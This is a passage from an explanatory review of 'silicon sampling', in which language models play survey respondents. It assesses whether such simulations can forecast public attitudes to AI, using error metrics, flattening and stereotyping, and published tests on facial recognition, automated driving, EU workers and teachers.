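# Can language-model simulated populations forecast how the public will react to AI?

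## How a language model is made to answer as a population, and what would make the answers valid

A silicon sample, sometimes called a synthetic sample, is a set of survey answers that a large language model produces while playing many respondents. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a given text continues. A researcher describes a person to the model, asks it a survey question and records the answer, then repeats this for thousands of other descriptions and tallies the answers like a poll. Researchers and companies use silicon samples to test questionnaires, estimate demand for a product or gauge how people might react to a policy. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, noted in May 2026 that some companies now put their questions to AI instead of to people.

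Simulated surveys are appealing because they are cheap. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, generated 60,360 completed questionnaires for about $300 by one method and $600 by another. It is harder to determine whether the answers should be believed, partly because "the simulation works" can mean several different things.

### From a list of people to a poll result

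Simulating a population starts with choosing people for the model to imitate. Lam and colleagues used the 2,012 residents of Singapore interviewed for the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. For each resident, they filled in a template with 14 traits, including age, citizenship, marital status, education, job, religion and ethnicity. This produced a persona prompt, which tells the model whom to play (you are a 52-year-old woman, you are married and have two children, and so on). They placed a passage from the human interviewers' script before the persona to set the scene in 2020, and the question with its numbered options after it.

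A model picks its words partly at random, so the same persona can give different answers on different tries. Lam and colleagues therefore ran each persona 30 times. The share for an option is the summed weight of the personas that chose it, divided by the summed weight of all personas. Weights matter when the profiles come from a survey that reached, say, too many retired people, but profiles drawn in the right proportions from a census can all count equally.

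Researchers often know what percentage of a group has each trait but have no data on individuals. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) built personas from such percentages, using eight traits from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey of US voters. They drew each trait separately, which breaks the links between traits, so the simulated electorate should contain too many conservative Democrats. Even so, on the 2020 presidential vote, the random personas came closer to the human result than personas copied one by one from the real respondents.

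Most researchers ask one question, or one short block of questions, in each fresh session so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Of 75 preprints that Lam and colleagues reviewed, 66 used this method and 17 sent many questions at once (eight did both). Human respondents, by contrast, remember their earlier answers. In a trial with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, the two methods produced nearly equal errors, so the choice between them seems to be mostly about cost.

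### Asking for the percentages directly

A model can also estimate a group's answers directly, without imitating its members. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), one instruction tells the model to "simulate an answer from" a group, and another tells it to "express the distribution of answers from" that group. Given the second instruction, the model might write that 50% of the group would pick the first option and 30% the next. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) compares counting each persona's single pick with an intermediate method, in which each persona states a set of probabilities and the researcher averages them.

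Different ways of getting a distribution of answers from a model give different results. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) had models imitate a biased coin. The models could state the odds fairly well and write out 30 flips in about the right proportion, but the probabilities from which they drew their next word were badly off. Meister and colleagues call the wider pattern a "knowledge-to-simulation gap", meaning that a model may state a group's distribution of answers correctly and still fail to reproduce it when sampled. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) explains that the probabilities are typically concentrated on a few answers far more sharply than human opinion is. If 60% of a group holds some view, persona after persona may choose it, and the simulated share drifts towards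 100%. Too little variety of answers within a group is called flattening.

Stated probabilities can be much more accurate than single answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the profiles of respondents to the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes. They scored the results by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Single answers scored between 0.056 and 0.090, and stated probabilities scored between 0.011 and 0.023. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also finds stated probabilities more accurate for most general-purpose models, but finds single answers more accurate for models trained on records of human behaviour.

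Single answers are still useful because a distribution stated for a whole group is more like a well-read commentator's opinion than a poll. It contains no individual respondents, so nobody can check how answers to one question relate to answers to another. The numbers also may not add up. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) gives the example of a model that, asked separately for each number, counts 100 black men, 102 other men and 300 men in total. The subgroups in a real survey always sum to the total, but with a model researchers have to test this. They have to test it with personas too, because describing the same population in more or less detail can change the total.

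### Algorithmic fidelity

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "silicon sample" in *Out of One, Many*, a study of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They saw a use for the bias that language models are often criticised for. GPT-3, they argued, contains many biases, each tied to a kind of person, and the right introductory text can call up any one of them. This works through ordinary next-word prediction. After "Can you come", the word "home" is more likely than "bananas", but after "Can you eat", "bananas" is more likely. A short life story given as introductory text changes the model's predictions in the same way.

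In symbols, let V be a vote and B a backstory. Then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories.

People who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters, so the model's P(B) is wrong. Argyle and colleagues replaced it with the mix of people in the ANES. This corrects the makeup of the sample but not P(V | B), the answer the model gives for each kind of person, and the validity of the simulated answers still depends on that term.

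They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those in human subpopulations. A model should meet at least four criteria.

1. Social Science Turing Test: people cannot tell the generated answers from human ones.
2. Backward Continuity: a reader of the answers can infer the main traits of the persona behind them.
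3. Forward Continuity: the answers follow naturally from the persona prompt in form, tone and content.
4. Pattern Correspondence: the answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as comparable human data.

Argyle and colleagues set no numerical threshold for any of these, asking instead for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups. In one of their studies, people and GPT-3 simulations of those people each listed four words to describe Republicans or Democrats, and 2,873 raters judged the lists. The raters thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists.

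Across the elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, *Out of One, Many* reports correlations of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 between the votes of real people and those of the matching silicon subjects. Over the same three elections, the error in the overall vote share grew from 1.3 points to 4.5 and then to 6.0. So individual votes matched more closely even as the estimate of the overall result got worse, and a six-point error is a bad one for a pollster. The match failed for pure independents, whose personas gave the model no party to predict from.

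These criteria leave a gap for forecasting, because a model could write flawlessly in the voice of a worried Republican and still get the number of worried Republicans wrong. Turing tests and continuity checks would not catch that error. Pattern correspondence comes closer, but it concerns relationships between variables rather than totals. Argyle and colleagues said explicitly that fidelity does not mean a model can simulate a specific individual. They mainly proposed silicon samples as a way to explore hypotheses before paying for human subjects, and the criteria are reasonable for that purpose.

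### Six claims and how to score them

It helps to separate the claims that someone might rest on a silicon sample. They run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Example | Human evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Topline: the share of the whole population that gives each answer | 52% of adults are more concerned than excited about AI | A poll of the population |
| Subgroup estimate: the same share within one group | 55% of adults under 30 are | The poll broken down by group, with enough people in each |
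| Relation between answers | People who expect AI to destroy jobs are more concerned | Both answers from the same individuals |
| One person's answer | This particular nurse is more concerned than excited | The nurse's own answer |
| Effect of a change | A new safety law would lower concern by five points | A randomised experiment |
| Later behaviour | Worried customers will cancel their subscriptions | Records of what customers did |

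The topline is the easiest to score. In June 2026 Pew asked American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. As McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report, 52% were more concerned than excited, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited. That leaves 2 points: 1% gave no answer, and rounding accounts for the rest. Set against these an invented silicon sample:

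| Answer | Pew, June 2026 | Silicon sample (invented) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 52 | 62 | 10 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 37 | 35 | 2 |
| More excited than concerned | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| No answer, or rounding | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The mean absolute error is the average gap, ignoring sign: (10 + 2 + 6 + 2) / 4 = 5 points. The total variation distance is half the summed gaps, 20 / 2 = 10 points, which means one silicon respondent in ten would have to switch answers for the two polls to agree. The mean absolute error makes the forecast look better, but it depends on the number of rows. Dropping the last row raises it to 6, though the forecast for the three real options has not changed. With ten answer options, a mean absolute error of 5 points would mean a total variation distance of 25. Comparing mean absolute errors across surveys therefore requires checking how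 many answer options each survey had.

The human benchmark, the survey against which the researcher scores the simulation, has errors of its own. Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 3,488 adults and reports a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.8 points. Sampling error could therefore easily explain a two-point gap between the simulation and the poll on "equally concerned and excited", but could not plausibly explain a ten-point gap on "more concerned". The margin leaves out any bias from people who never took part. Of the panel members Pew invited, 86% responded, but Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3%, which also counts refusals at recruitment and later dropouts.

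### Why more simulated respondents do not help

Simulated respondents are cheap, so it is tempting to add more of them. In the invented sample 62% are more concerned. With 1,000 independent answers the usual margin of error around that figure is about 3 points; with 100,000 it is 0.3. But the margin is closing in on 62, and the human figure is 52. For a share p and n respondents,

expected squared error = bias² + p(1 − p) / n.

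The number of respondents appears only in the second term. Past a certain point, adding answers misleads the reader by producing a very narrow interval around a wrong number. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example with a true share of 0.4 and a simulated share of 0.6. The interval is wide enough to include the true share when there are only a few simulated answers, but not from about 18 answers on.

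Real data show the same thing on a smaller scale. Sun and colleagues simulated the 2020 vote ten times, with 5,441 new personas each time. Biden's share ranged from 56.6% to 58.0%, compared with just under 59% among the human respondents. If the results scattered evenly around the human figure, all ten would fall below it only about one time in a thousand. The bias averages around 1.4 points, which is excellent for this field, but adding more personas would not remove it.

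### Why a correct topline is not enough

A silicon sample can get the topline exactly right and still be wrong about the groups within it. Suppose half the population are Republicans and half Democrats, and 54% of the real Republicans and 50% of the real Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI. The silicon sample has 64% and 40%. Both average 52%, so the topline error is zero, but each party is off by 10 points and the difference between them has grown from 4 points to 24. Exaggerating differences between groups is called stereotyping. In practice, too, subgroup errors can be larger than the topline error. *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, by the American polling firm Verasight, describes an earlier test in which simulated approval of Donald Trump was about 4 points off overall and more than 10 points off by subgroup.

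Pew's figures by age show why this matters for AI. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the share of adults more concerned than excited rose from 50% to 52%. Among those under 30 it rose from 47% to 55%, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 52% to 47%. A simulation that repeated the 2025 numbers would have been only two points too low for adults overall, but eight points too low for those under 30.

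Errors that differ by group also bias estimates of how one variable relates to another. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this bias. If the simulated answer is regressed on group membership Z, and the model's error is ε, the estimated difference between the groups is off by Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z). For two groups, this equals the error in one minus the error in the other. In the party example, that is 10 − (−10) = 20 points, which accounts for the whole excess even though the average error is zero. High accuracy doesn't prevent this bias. The paper cites a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90% accurate produced a regression estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

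Lam and colleagues found this problem with GPT-5.4. Their silicon averages were off by about 0.4 standard deviations, which they call moderately faithful, but their map of which opinions tend to go together looked little like the one from real Singaporeans. Flattening probably explains much of the mismatch, because if practically every simulated person gives the same answer to a question, that answer cannot vary with their other opinions. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10, the human average for claiming benefits without entitlement was 2.5, while the silicon average was 1.00.

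In the Singapore study, only about 40% of the simulated answers matched those of the real person behind the persona. Part of the mismatch is unavoidable, since two people of the same age, job and religion often disagree. Chen and colleagues use a fairer benchmark, a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the General Social Survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and none of the four models beat it. On values questions from 63 countries, the models' single answers were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. Stronger models have appeared since, though the more capable of the four did not match the table. A digital twin, a simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers or interview, gives the model much more information about that person, but results vary a good deal from test to test.

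Asking how people will react to something usually means asking how their opinions will change. To estimate the change, the researcher runs two simulated polls that differ in one respect, such as a sentence announcing a new law, and subtracts one result from the other. The estimate can be good even if both polls are inaccurate. If the model overstates concern by 10 points in each, for example, the error cancels. This works only if the announcement does not alter the error, and the evidence on how well models estimate effects is mixed. Hullman and colleagues describe a test by Cui and colleagues on 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. However, the models also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human subjects had shown none, and their effects were larger on average. These errors are serious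 for forecasting because the public sometimes hardly reacts to a change.

Success on a familiar question also doesn't automatically carry over to a new one. As Hullman and colleagues point out, a good score is evidence about other questions only if the test material was absent from the model's training text, or if the researcher sampled the test questions at random from a defined set. Pew has asked about concern and excitement over AI every year since 2021 and published the results. A model that gets this question right may have learned something about Americans, or it may be repeating Pew's results from its training text.

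Even a simulation that reproduced a poll perfectly might not predict behaviour, because what people tell a pollster may differ from what they do. Among Americans under 30, a majority are now more concerned than excited about AI, and McClain and Park note that most of them also say they use chatbots. Someone who predicted their use of AI from their feelings about it could have been quite wrong, even with an exact measure of those feelings.

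## Tests on survey questions about AI

Researchers have tested silicon samples on elections and moral values far more often than on AI. Only four published studies appear to give a model information about real survey respondents and then score its answers about AI against theirs. They cover facial recognition, automated driving, AI in the workplace and AI in schools. None includes questions about an AI law or how a chatbot should behave, and survey teams had collected the human answers in all four before the models ran. The studies therefore test whether models can reproduce people's opinions of fairly familiar kinds of AI, which is easier than predicting a reaction to something new.

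### What the model needs to know about a person

Ma (2025), in *Evaluating Silicon Sampling*, simulated 6,076 respondents to a facial recognition survey by Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel: 1,629 in China, 1,537 in Germany, 1,512 in the United Kingdom and 1,398 in the United States. In February 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 each role-played every respondent, rating facial recognition in general, in public and in the private sphere from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly accept).

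Ma wrote three personas for each respondent. The first gave only demographics: age, gender, income, education, minority status, and whether the person lived in a rural or urban area. The second instead described the person's experience and opinions, such as how often they used facial recognition, where they thought it useful, and whether they found it reliable. The third combined the two.

The average error in this study is the average distance between a simulated answer and the same person's real answer, in points on the five-point scale, so it can't be compared with the percentage-point errors of polls. Ma also reports weighted kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa squares each error, so mistaking a 1 for a 5 counts sixteen times as much as mistaking a 1 for a 2.

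| Model | Persona includes | Average error: general / public / private | Kappa: general / public / private |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Demographics | 0.90 / 1.13 / 1.14 | 0.04 / 0.03 / −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | Experience and opinions | 0.85 / 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.42 / 0.42 / 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | Both | 0.83 / 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.42 / 0.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Demographics | 0.93 / 1.10 / 1.73 | 0.06 / 0.03 / 0.02 |
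| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Experience and opinions | 0.75 / 0.86 / 0.91 | 0.39 / 0.38 / 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Both | 0.79 / 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.44 / 0.40 / 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Demographics | 0.94 / 1.32 / 1.42 | 0.03 / 0.01 / 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Experience and opinions | 0.76 / 0.93 / 1.12 | 0.40 / 0.32 / 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Both | 0.79 / 0.89 / 0.95 | 0.45 / 0.42 / 0.37 |

With demographics alone, the models could barely distinguish supporters of facial recognition from opponents. The average error partly hides this, because giving everyone a similar middling answer keeps it fairly low. If real answers were spread evenly across the five options, for instance, answering 3 every time would miss by only 1.2 points on average but have a kappa of 0. When Ma added experience and opinions, GPT-4o's average error on the general question fell only from 0.90 to 0.83, but its kappa rose from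 0.04 to 0.43.

Ma pools the four countries and leaves a comparison between them to future work, so the paper doesn't report errors for each country. Ma also doesn't list country among the personas' traits, and the paper's sample persona doesn't name one. If all the prompts followed that sample, the model would have received the same description for a 32-year-old woman in rural China as for a similar woman in rural Germany, and could not have reproduced any difference between the two countries. The near-zero kappas for demographics may therefore slightly understate what the models can do. Ma doesn't report what share of the simulated people accepted facial recognition either, so the accuracy of the models' overall estimate is unknown.

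The improvement from adding opinions is real but not very surprising. Someone who thinks facial recognition is efficient, useful at airports and more reliable than the alternatives will probably accept it. A model could predict this from the wording alone.

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) tested this possibility in *LLMs as survey respondents*. They gave three newer models (Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small) about 20%, 50% or 80% of each respondent's answers and had them fill in the rest. One survey covered 500 people's attitudes to automated driving. The other, with 426 people, was about light electric vehicles, which are unrelated to AI but make a useful comparison. As a baseline, they used a program that only measures similarity of meaning. It turns each question and possible answer into a sentence beginning with "I agree that" or a similar phrase, then picks the answer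 whose sentence is closest to one the respondent has already endorsed.

On automated driving, all three models beat the baseline regardless of how many answers they were given. On light electric vehicles, they did no better than the baseline when given only 20% of the answers. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl point out that the driving data are publicly available and the light electric vehicle data are not, so the models' training data may have included the driving data. Automated driving is also much more widely studied. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but either would be a bad sign for forecasts about a new AI product, which has no published survey or large literature.

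The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that runs large international deliberations on AI called Global Dialogues, wants to apply a similar test to whole groups. In the test described in CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, a model receives a group's profile, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, and some of the group's real answers. In CIP's example, 70% of the group find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable and 40% are neutral about bonds with fictional characters. The model then predicts what percentage of the group will choose each answer to a question it has not seen, in this case how acceptable it is to form an emotional bond with an AI chatbot. The evaluator compares these predictions with the percentages among the real participants.

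CIP wants to test whether predictions are accurate, whether they improve with more information about the group, and whether they are equally accurate for different populations. The name "digital twin" is slightly confusing because it usually means a model of one person, and these represent groups. When CIP published this description, it was piloting the framework and planning a leaderboard of models, but the description contains no scores. Any scores will need a baseline like the one for automated driving, because a question about bonds with chatbots is quite similar to one about bonds with fictional characters, so copying the group's earlier percentages might do rather well.

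### Averages and differences between countries

Forecasters usually care more about averages than about individuals. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) is the largest test of how well personas predict averages. It used a Eurobarometer survey on AI and the future of work that interviewers conducted in all 27 EU member states in April and May 2024. Its personas were much more detailed than Ma's. Each included country, occupation, financial difficulties, political interest, trust in institutions and contact with AI at work, but none of the answers the model had to predict.

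D'Ecclesiis and colleagues combined the survey questions into three indices, each running from 1 (unfavourable) to 4 (favourable). The first measures attitudes to AI and other recent digital technology in general, the second measures the perceived effects of AI on working life, and the third covers specific uses by employers, including recruitment, monitoring, performance assessment and automated dismissal. The table shows the simulated average minus the human average, for 10,935 people on the general index and 12,583 on the other two.

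| Model | AI in general | Effects on working life | Specific uses by employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.070 | −0.065 | −0.255 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.020 | +0.068 | −0.272 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.009 | +0.146 | −0.331 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.179 | −0.424 | −0.686 |

GPT and Gemini almost exactly matched Europeans' views on AI in general, but all four models overstated Europeans' hostility to specific uses. A gap of 0.26 on a scale from 1 to 4 is around 40% of the standard deviation among real respondents, and Grok's gap is larger than the whole standard deviation. The same model, with the same persona, can therefore be accurate about AI in general and clearly wrong about employers' use of it. This is a problem for anyone using silicon samples to study policy, since laws tend to deal with particular uses.

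The models predicted individuals' answers poorly, even with so much information. Their answers had correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 with the real ones. A random forest, a standard statistical method that learns from other respondents' answers, reached 0.50 to 0.54 with the same information. Assigning everyone the human average would also have produced a smaller squared error than the models did in nine of the twelve combinations of model and index, judging by the published figures. That comparison is somewhat harsh, because a good silicon sample should contain varied answers and squared error penalizes variety, but the simulated answers are still too inaccurate to treat as the views of particular people.

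The models did better at ranking groups. On the two broader indices, the simulated averages by age and education correlated with the human ones at 0.97 or more, although the models mostly exaggerated the differences between groups. Country averages correlated less well, at between 0.40 and 0.73 on those two indices. For attitudes to specific uses of AI, the country correlation was 0.65 for Claude and below 0.2 for GPT and Grok. The simulated answers may also depend too little on people's experience with AI. Contact with AI at work was the strongest predictor of real attitudes to specific uses, but only the fourth strongest in Claude's simulated answers.

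*Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2026) covers many more countries, with much less detailed personas. It used the answers of 278,383 teachers to an OECD survey. Five questions were about benefits of AI, such as better lesson plans, and five were about risks, such as cheating and threats to students' privacy. Four models answered as "a primary or secondary school teacher", each with more and with less reasoning before the answer. Tao and colleagues ran each set-up ten times, first without naming a country and then naming each one in turn.

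When no country was specified, every model overstated the benefits that teachers see in AI, giving scores close to or above those of the most enthusiastic country. Most models also overstated the risks, and GPT-5.2's risk score was higher than any country's. No country's teachers saw both benefits and risks as strongly as the simulated teachers did. Teachers in Vietnam and Kazakhstan reported strong benefits and low risks, while those in France and most Nordic countries saw fewer benefits and more risks. American and Australian teachers were the closest to the simulated ones.

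Naming the country helped little. For Gemini 3 Flash with little reasoning, the average gap on benefits fell from 0.82 to 0.70 points on a four-point scale. For Claude 4.5 Haiku with more reasoning, it rose from 0.33 to 0.38. Gemini had the largest gap but was by far the best at ranking countries by perceived benefits, with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with −0.13 for Claude with little reasoning. Gemini could therefore have been of some use to an education ministry asking whether Danish teachers are more sceptical than Vietnamese ones, but it would have badly misled the ministry about how sceptical Danish teachers are.

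More reasoning did not reliably help either. It reduced Gemini's gap on benefits from 0.70 to 0.50 but increased its gap on risks from 0.11 to 0.29. The ten repetitions also did not resemble answers from a population. Without a country in the prompt, six of the eight set-ups gave the same answer all ten times on at least seven of the ten questions. This is an extreme case of flattening, partly because the design gave the models no individual teachers to play.

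Timing might explain part of the mismatch in levels. The teachers answered during the survey's 2023–2024 cycle, but the models are more recent, and teachers may have come to see more benefits and more risks since then. Timing less easily explains why the simulated countries differ so little. Models stronger than any in these four studies are now available and may do better. However, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found no model that was best on every measure, and the effect of extra reasoning on the teachers' answers gives little reason to expect that capability alone will fix the problem.

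The tests are also easier than real polls in one respect, because they mostly leave out people without an opinion. Ma removed non-responses, and Tao and colleagues treated "I don't know" as missing. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues kept only people with complete answers and profiles, which left 10,935 of 16,835 for the general index. The undecided can be a large part of the result when many people have hardly thought about a technology. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 19% were not sure how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years. A simulation that gives everyone an opinion would be wrong about those people.

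### When the models agree with one another

Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony*, give a reason for caution about trying to catch such errors by running several models and trusting the answers on which they agree. They had surveyed 420 software developers and other tech workers in Silicon Valley, and they asked five AI platforms to generate 420 completed questionnaires each. The survey covers ethics and politics in technology companies, with some questions on biased algorithms. Although it is not about AI as such, it is still relevant, partly because the respondents are the kind of people who build AI products and partly because many of the questions were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

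Roughly 30% of the simulated developers would build a feature that restricted people's freedom if their company pressed them to, compared with 74% of the real developers. Political centrists in the human survey were the least concerned about the effects of technology, but the models presented them as the sensible middle. The models did well where the human answers matched a familiar story, such as that technology has both good and bad effects on democracy. Their results were much more similar to one another than to those of the human survey.

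Miklian and colleagues used a crude method, uploading the questionnaire and asking each chatbot to produce the whole sample in batches, so the chatbot had to invent the people as well as their answers. They dropped DeepSeek from the later analysis because it repeated itself word for word. The paper also contradicts itself on the share of developers who said that the chief executive's ideology shapes products. It reports in one place that this share was at most 50% in every model's sample, and in another that it was at least 75% in all of them, close to the human figure of 81%, so that comparison is best ignored. The similarity between models is more believable, since they learn from much the same text. It also makes agreement among five models much weaker evidence than agreement among five separate polls.

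### Whether models favour AI

An error that all models share would be especially troublesome if it concerned AI itself. Companies that sell AI train the models on text that people in the industry have contributed to heavily, and those people are unusually optimistic about AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 10% of the public. It cites a 2025 Pew report in which the figures were 56% of experts and 17% of the public. The percentages differ a lot between the two surveys, but both show a large gap in the same direction.

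Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025) make the most direct comparison of models with people in *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis*. They gave seven models, including GPT-4, a set of 39 questions about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a human's. On a scale where 5 is most positive, the models averaged 3.77 and the humans 2.97. Even the least positive model, Google's Bard at 3.32, scored higher than the most positive of the three human samples, at 3.09. But the models date from December 2023, and the humans were 337 volunteers, mostly from Serbia and recruited largely through universities. The gap is large enough to suggest that these models favoured AI, but it is weak evidence of how far they were from any country's population.

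In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) avoid the problem of unrepresentative volunteers by comparing models with official records. They first asked 11 models for advice on what to study, which career to pursue, where to invest and what kind of company to start. The models included AI in 75% of their lists of five recommendations, usually in first place. This doesn't prove a bias, because recommending AI might be good advice.

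Trabelsi and colleagues' next experiment is more convincing. The models estimated salaries for 2,004 American jobs, half in AI and half outside it, matched by occupation, state, industry and pay level. The models overestimated the salaries of AI jobs by 11.0% and of the matching jobs by 3.5%. Changing only the job title to one that mentioned AI raised the estimate by about 10%, while the real difference between matched jobs was less than 3%. To check whether the bias applied to technology in general, the researchers also compared university programmes in AI with programmes in neighbouring fields such as computer science and cybersecurity. The models overestimated the number of degrees and other qualifications from AI programmes by about 28% more. All 11 models showed the bias in both the salary and the degree estimates.

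These results all concern models speaking for themselves. So do those in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025), which compares 75 models with 376 Americans on what makes a good AI system, because each model is told to answer "as an AI model". A model that recommends a career in AI to everyone could, in principle, still give a good imitation of a nurse who distrusts AI. For forecasting, it matters whether the lean toward AI persists when the model plays somebody else.

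The studies with personas had mixed results. The simulated teachers overrated the benefits of AI, as an optimistic bias would predict, but they mostly overrated the risks too. The simulated Europeans roughly matched real ones on AI in general but were too negative about how employers use it. Miklian and colleagues came closest to finding straightforward optimism, though their question was about technology in general. Most of their simulated developers thought technology was good for democracy, while the real ones were much more worried.

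So the models' tendency to favour AI does not seem to carry over into personas in any simple way. The models may instead be repeating the published debate on each topic. Articles about AI in schools tend to list many benefits and many risks, whereas articles about automated hiring and firing are mostly critical. No study has tested this guess, but it would fit the pattern better than a general bias in favour of AI. Whatever the cause, a forecaster cannot correct the error by subtracting a fixed number of points, because it changes sign from one question about AI to the next.

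### Public opinion as a moving target

Public opinion about AI is also difficult to measure by surveying real people. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that 77% of its respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% must have felt both. A survey that asked only one of the two questions would have missed this overlap. A silicon sample could also match either figure without correctly estimating how many people hold both views.

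People may also disagree so much that a model has little to predict. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes a language model fitted to laypeople's ratings of 234 scenarios in which AI causes harm. Six or seven people rated each scenario, and the average agreement between raters was 0.07, where 1 would be perfect. If 0.07 is the reliability of a single rater, the average of seven ratings has a reliability of only about 0.35, and even a flawless simulation could not be expected to correlate with such averages at much more than 0.6. A low score on a benchmark like this would partly reflect noise in the human ratings.

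Opinion is also changing. In Pew's polls, the share of American adults who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, while the gap between Republicans and Democrats closed. A model that relied on the 2021 results would now underestimate concern by 15 points and predict a partisan gap that no longer exists. The party error might be more damaging, because party is among the first traits researchers include in an American persona and models already tend to exaggerate its effect.

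Older data would also give a misleading picture of how familiar people are with AI. Pew Research Center found that 26% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI in December 2022, compared with 48% in February 2026. In July 2023, 18% had ever used ChatGPT, and by February 2026, 44% said they currently used it. This comparison probably understates the growth because the later figure leaves out people who had stopped using it. A model trained mainly on older text would portray a typical office worker as someone who has read about chatbots, although many office workers now use one at work.

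Adjusting every answer towards greater worry would not solve this, because attitudes to AI don't all change in the same way. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%. The share with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly was 59% both times. A forecaster who knew only that people had become more worried about AI might well have expected both shares to rise.

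Trends in one country are also a poor guide to trends in others. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. The OECD's teacher survey found a similar contrast between Vietnam and the Nordic countries. When simulating these teachers, most of the models gave roughly the same answers whichever country the prompt named.

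A researcher can update some of this by hand. If a new survey shows that half of adults use chatbots, half of the personas can be chatbot users. As in *Out of One, Many*, this corrects only the mix of people. The model's answers for each kind of person may also be out of date. People who tried ChatGPT in early 2023 were probably keener on new technology than the average user is now. By February 2026, a quarter of American chatbot users told Pew Research Center that they enjoyed using them not too much or not at all. A model that learned about chatbot users from the early enthusiasts would still overstate how much users like AI, even with the right number of them in the sample.

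## Replications of general opinion surveys

General opinion surveys cover subjects such as politics, morals and trust. If the errors found in tests on questions about AI also appear when simulating these surveys, the cause is probably the method rather than the subject of AI. The surveys also ask each person dozens of questions, so researchers can check how opinions relate to one another as well as how many people hold each one.

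### Good averages, wrong relationships

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early test in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*. They had ChatGPT play respondents to the ANES, the American voter survey, and rate political and social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were close to the human ones, but individual ratings varied too little from person to person. Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed the ratings. Even an identical prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period, so a pollster who repeated the survey could have mistaken a change in ChatGPT for a change in public opinion.

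Bisbee and colleagues then used both sets of answers to estimate how the ratings vary with traits such as age or party. A regression coefficient measures each relationship. If ratings of the police are 3 points warmer for each extra decade of age, for example, the coefficient is +3 per decade. Of the coefficients estimated from ChatGPT's answers, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, compared with the roughly 5% that would differ by chance in a perfect simulation. Of those that differed significantly, 32% had the opposite sign, so a researcher would have got the direction of the relationship wrong for about 15% of all coefficients.

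### What newer models changed

That version of ChatGPT is now very old. Verasight has tested several times whether newer models do better. In its first test, it compared 1,500 simulated answers with 1,500 real ones and tried five OpenAI models. The best was GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model. o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released after Verasight had drafted the paper, both did worse.

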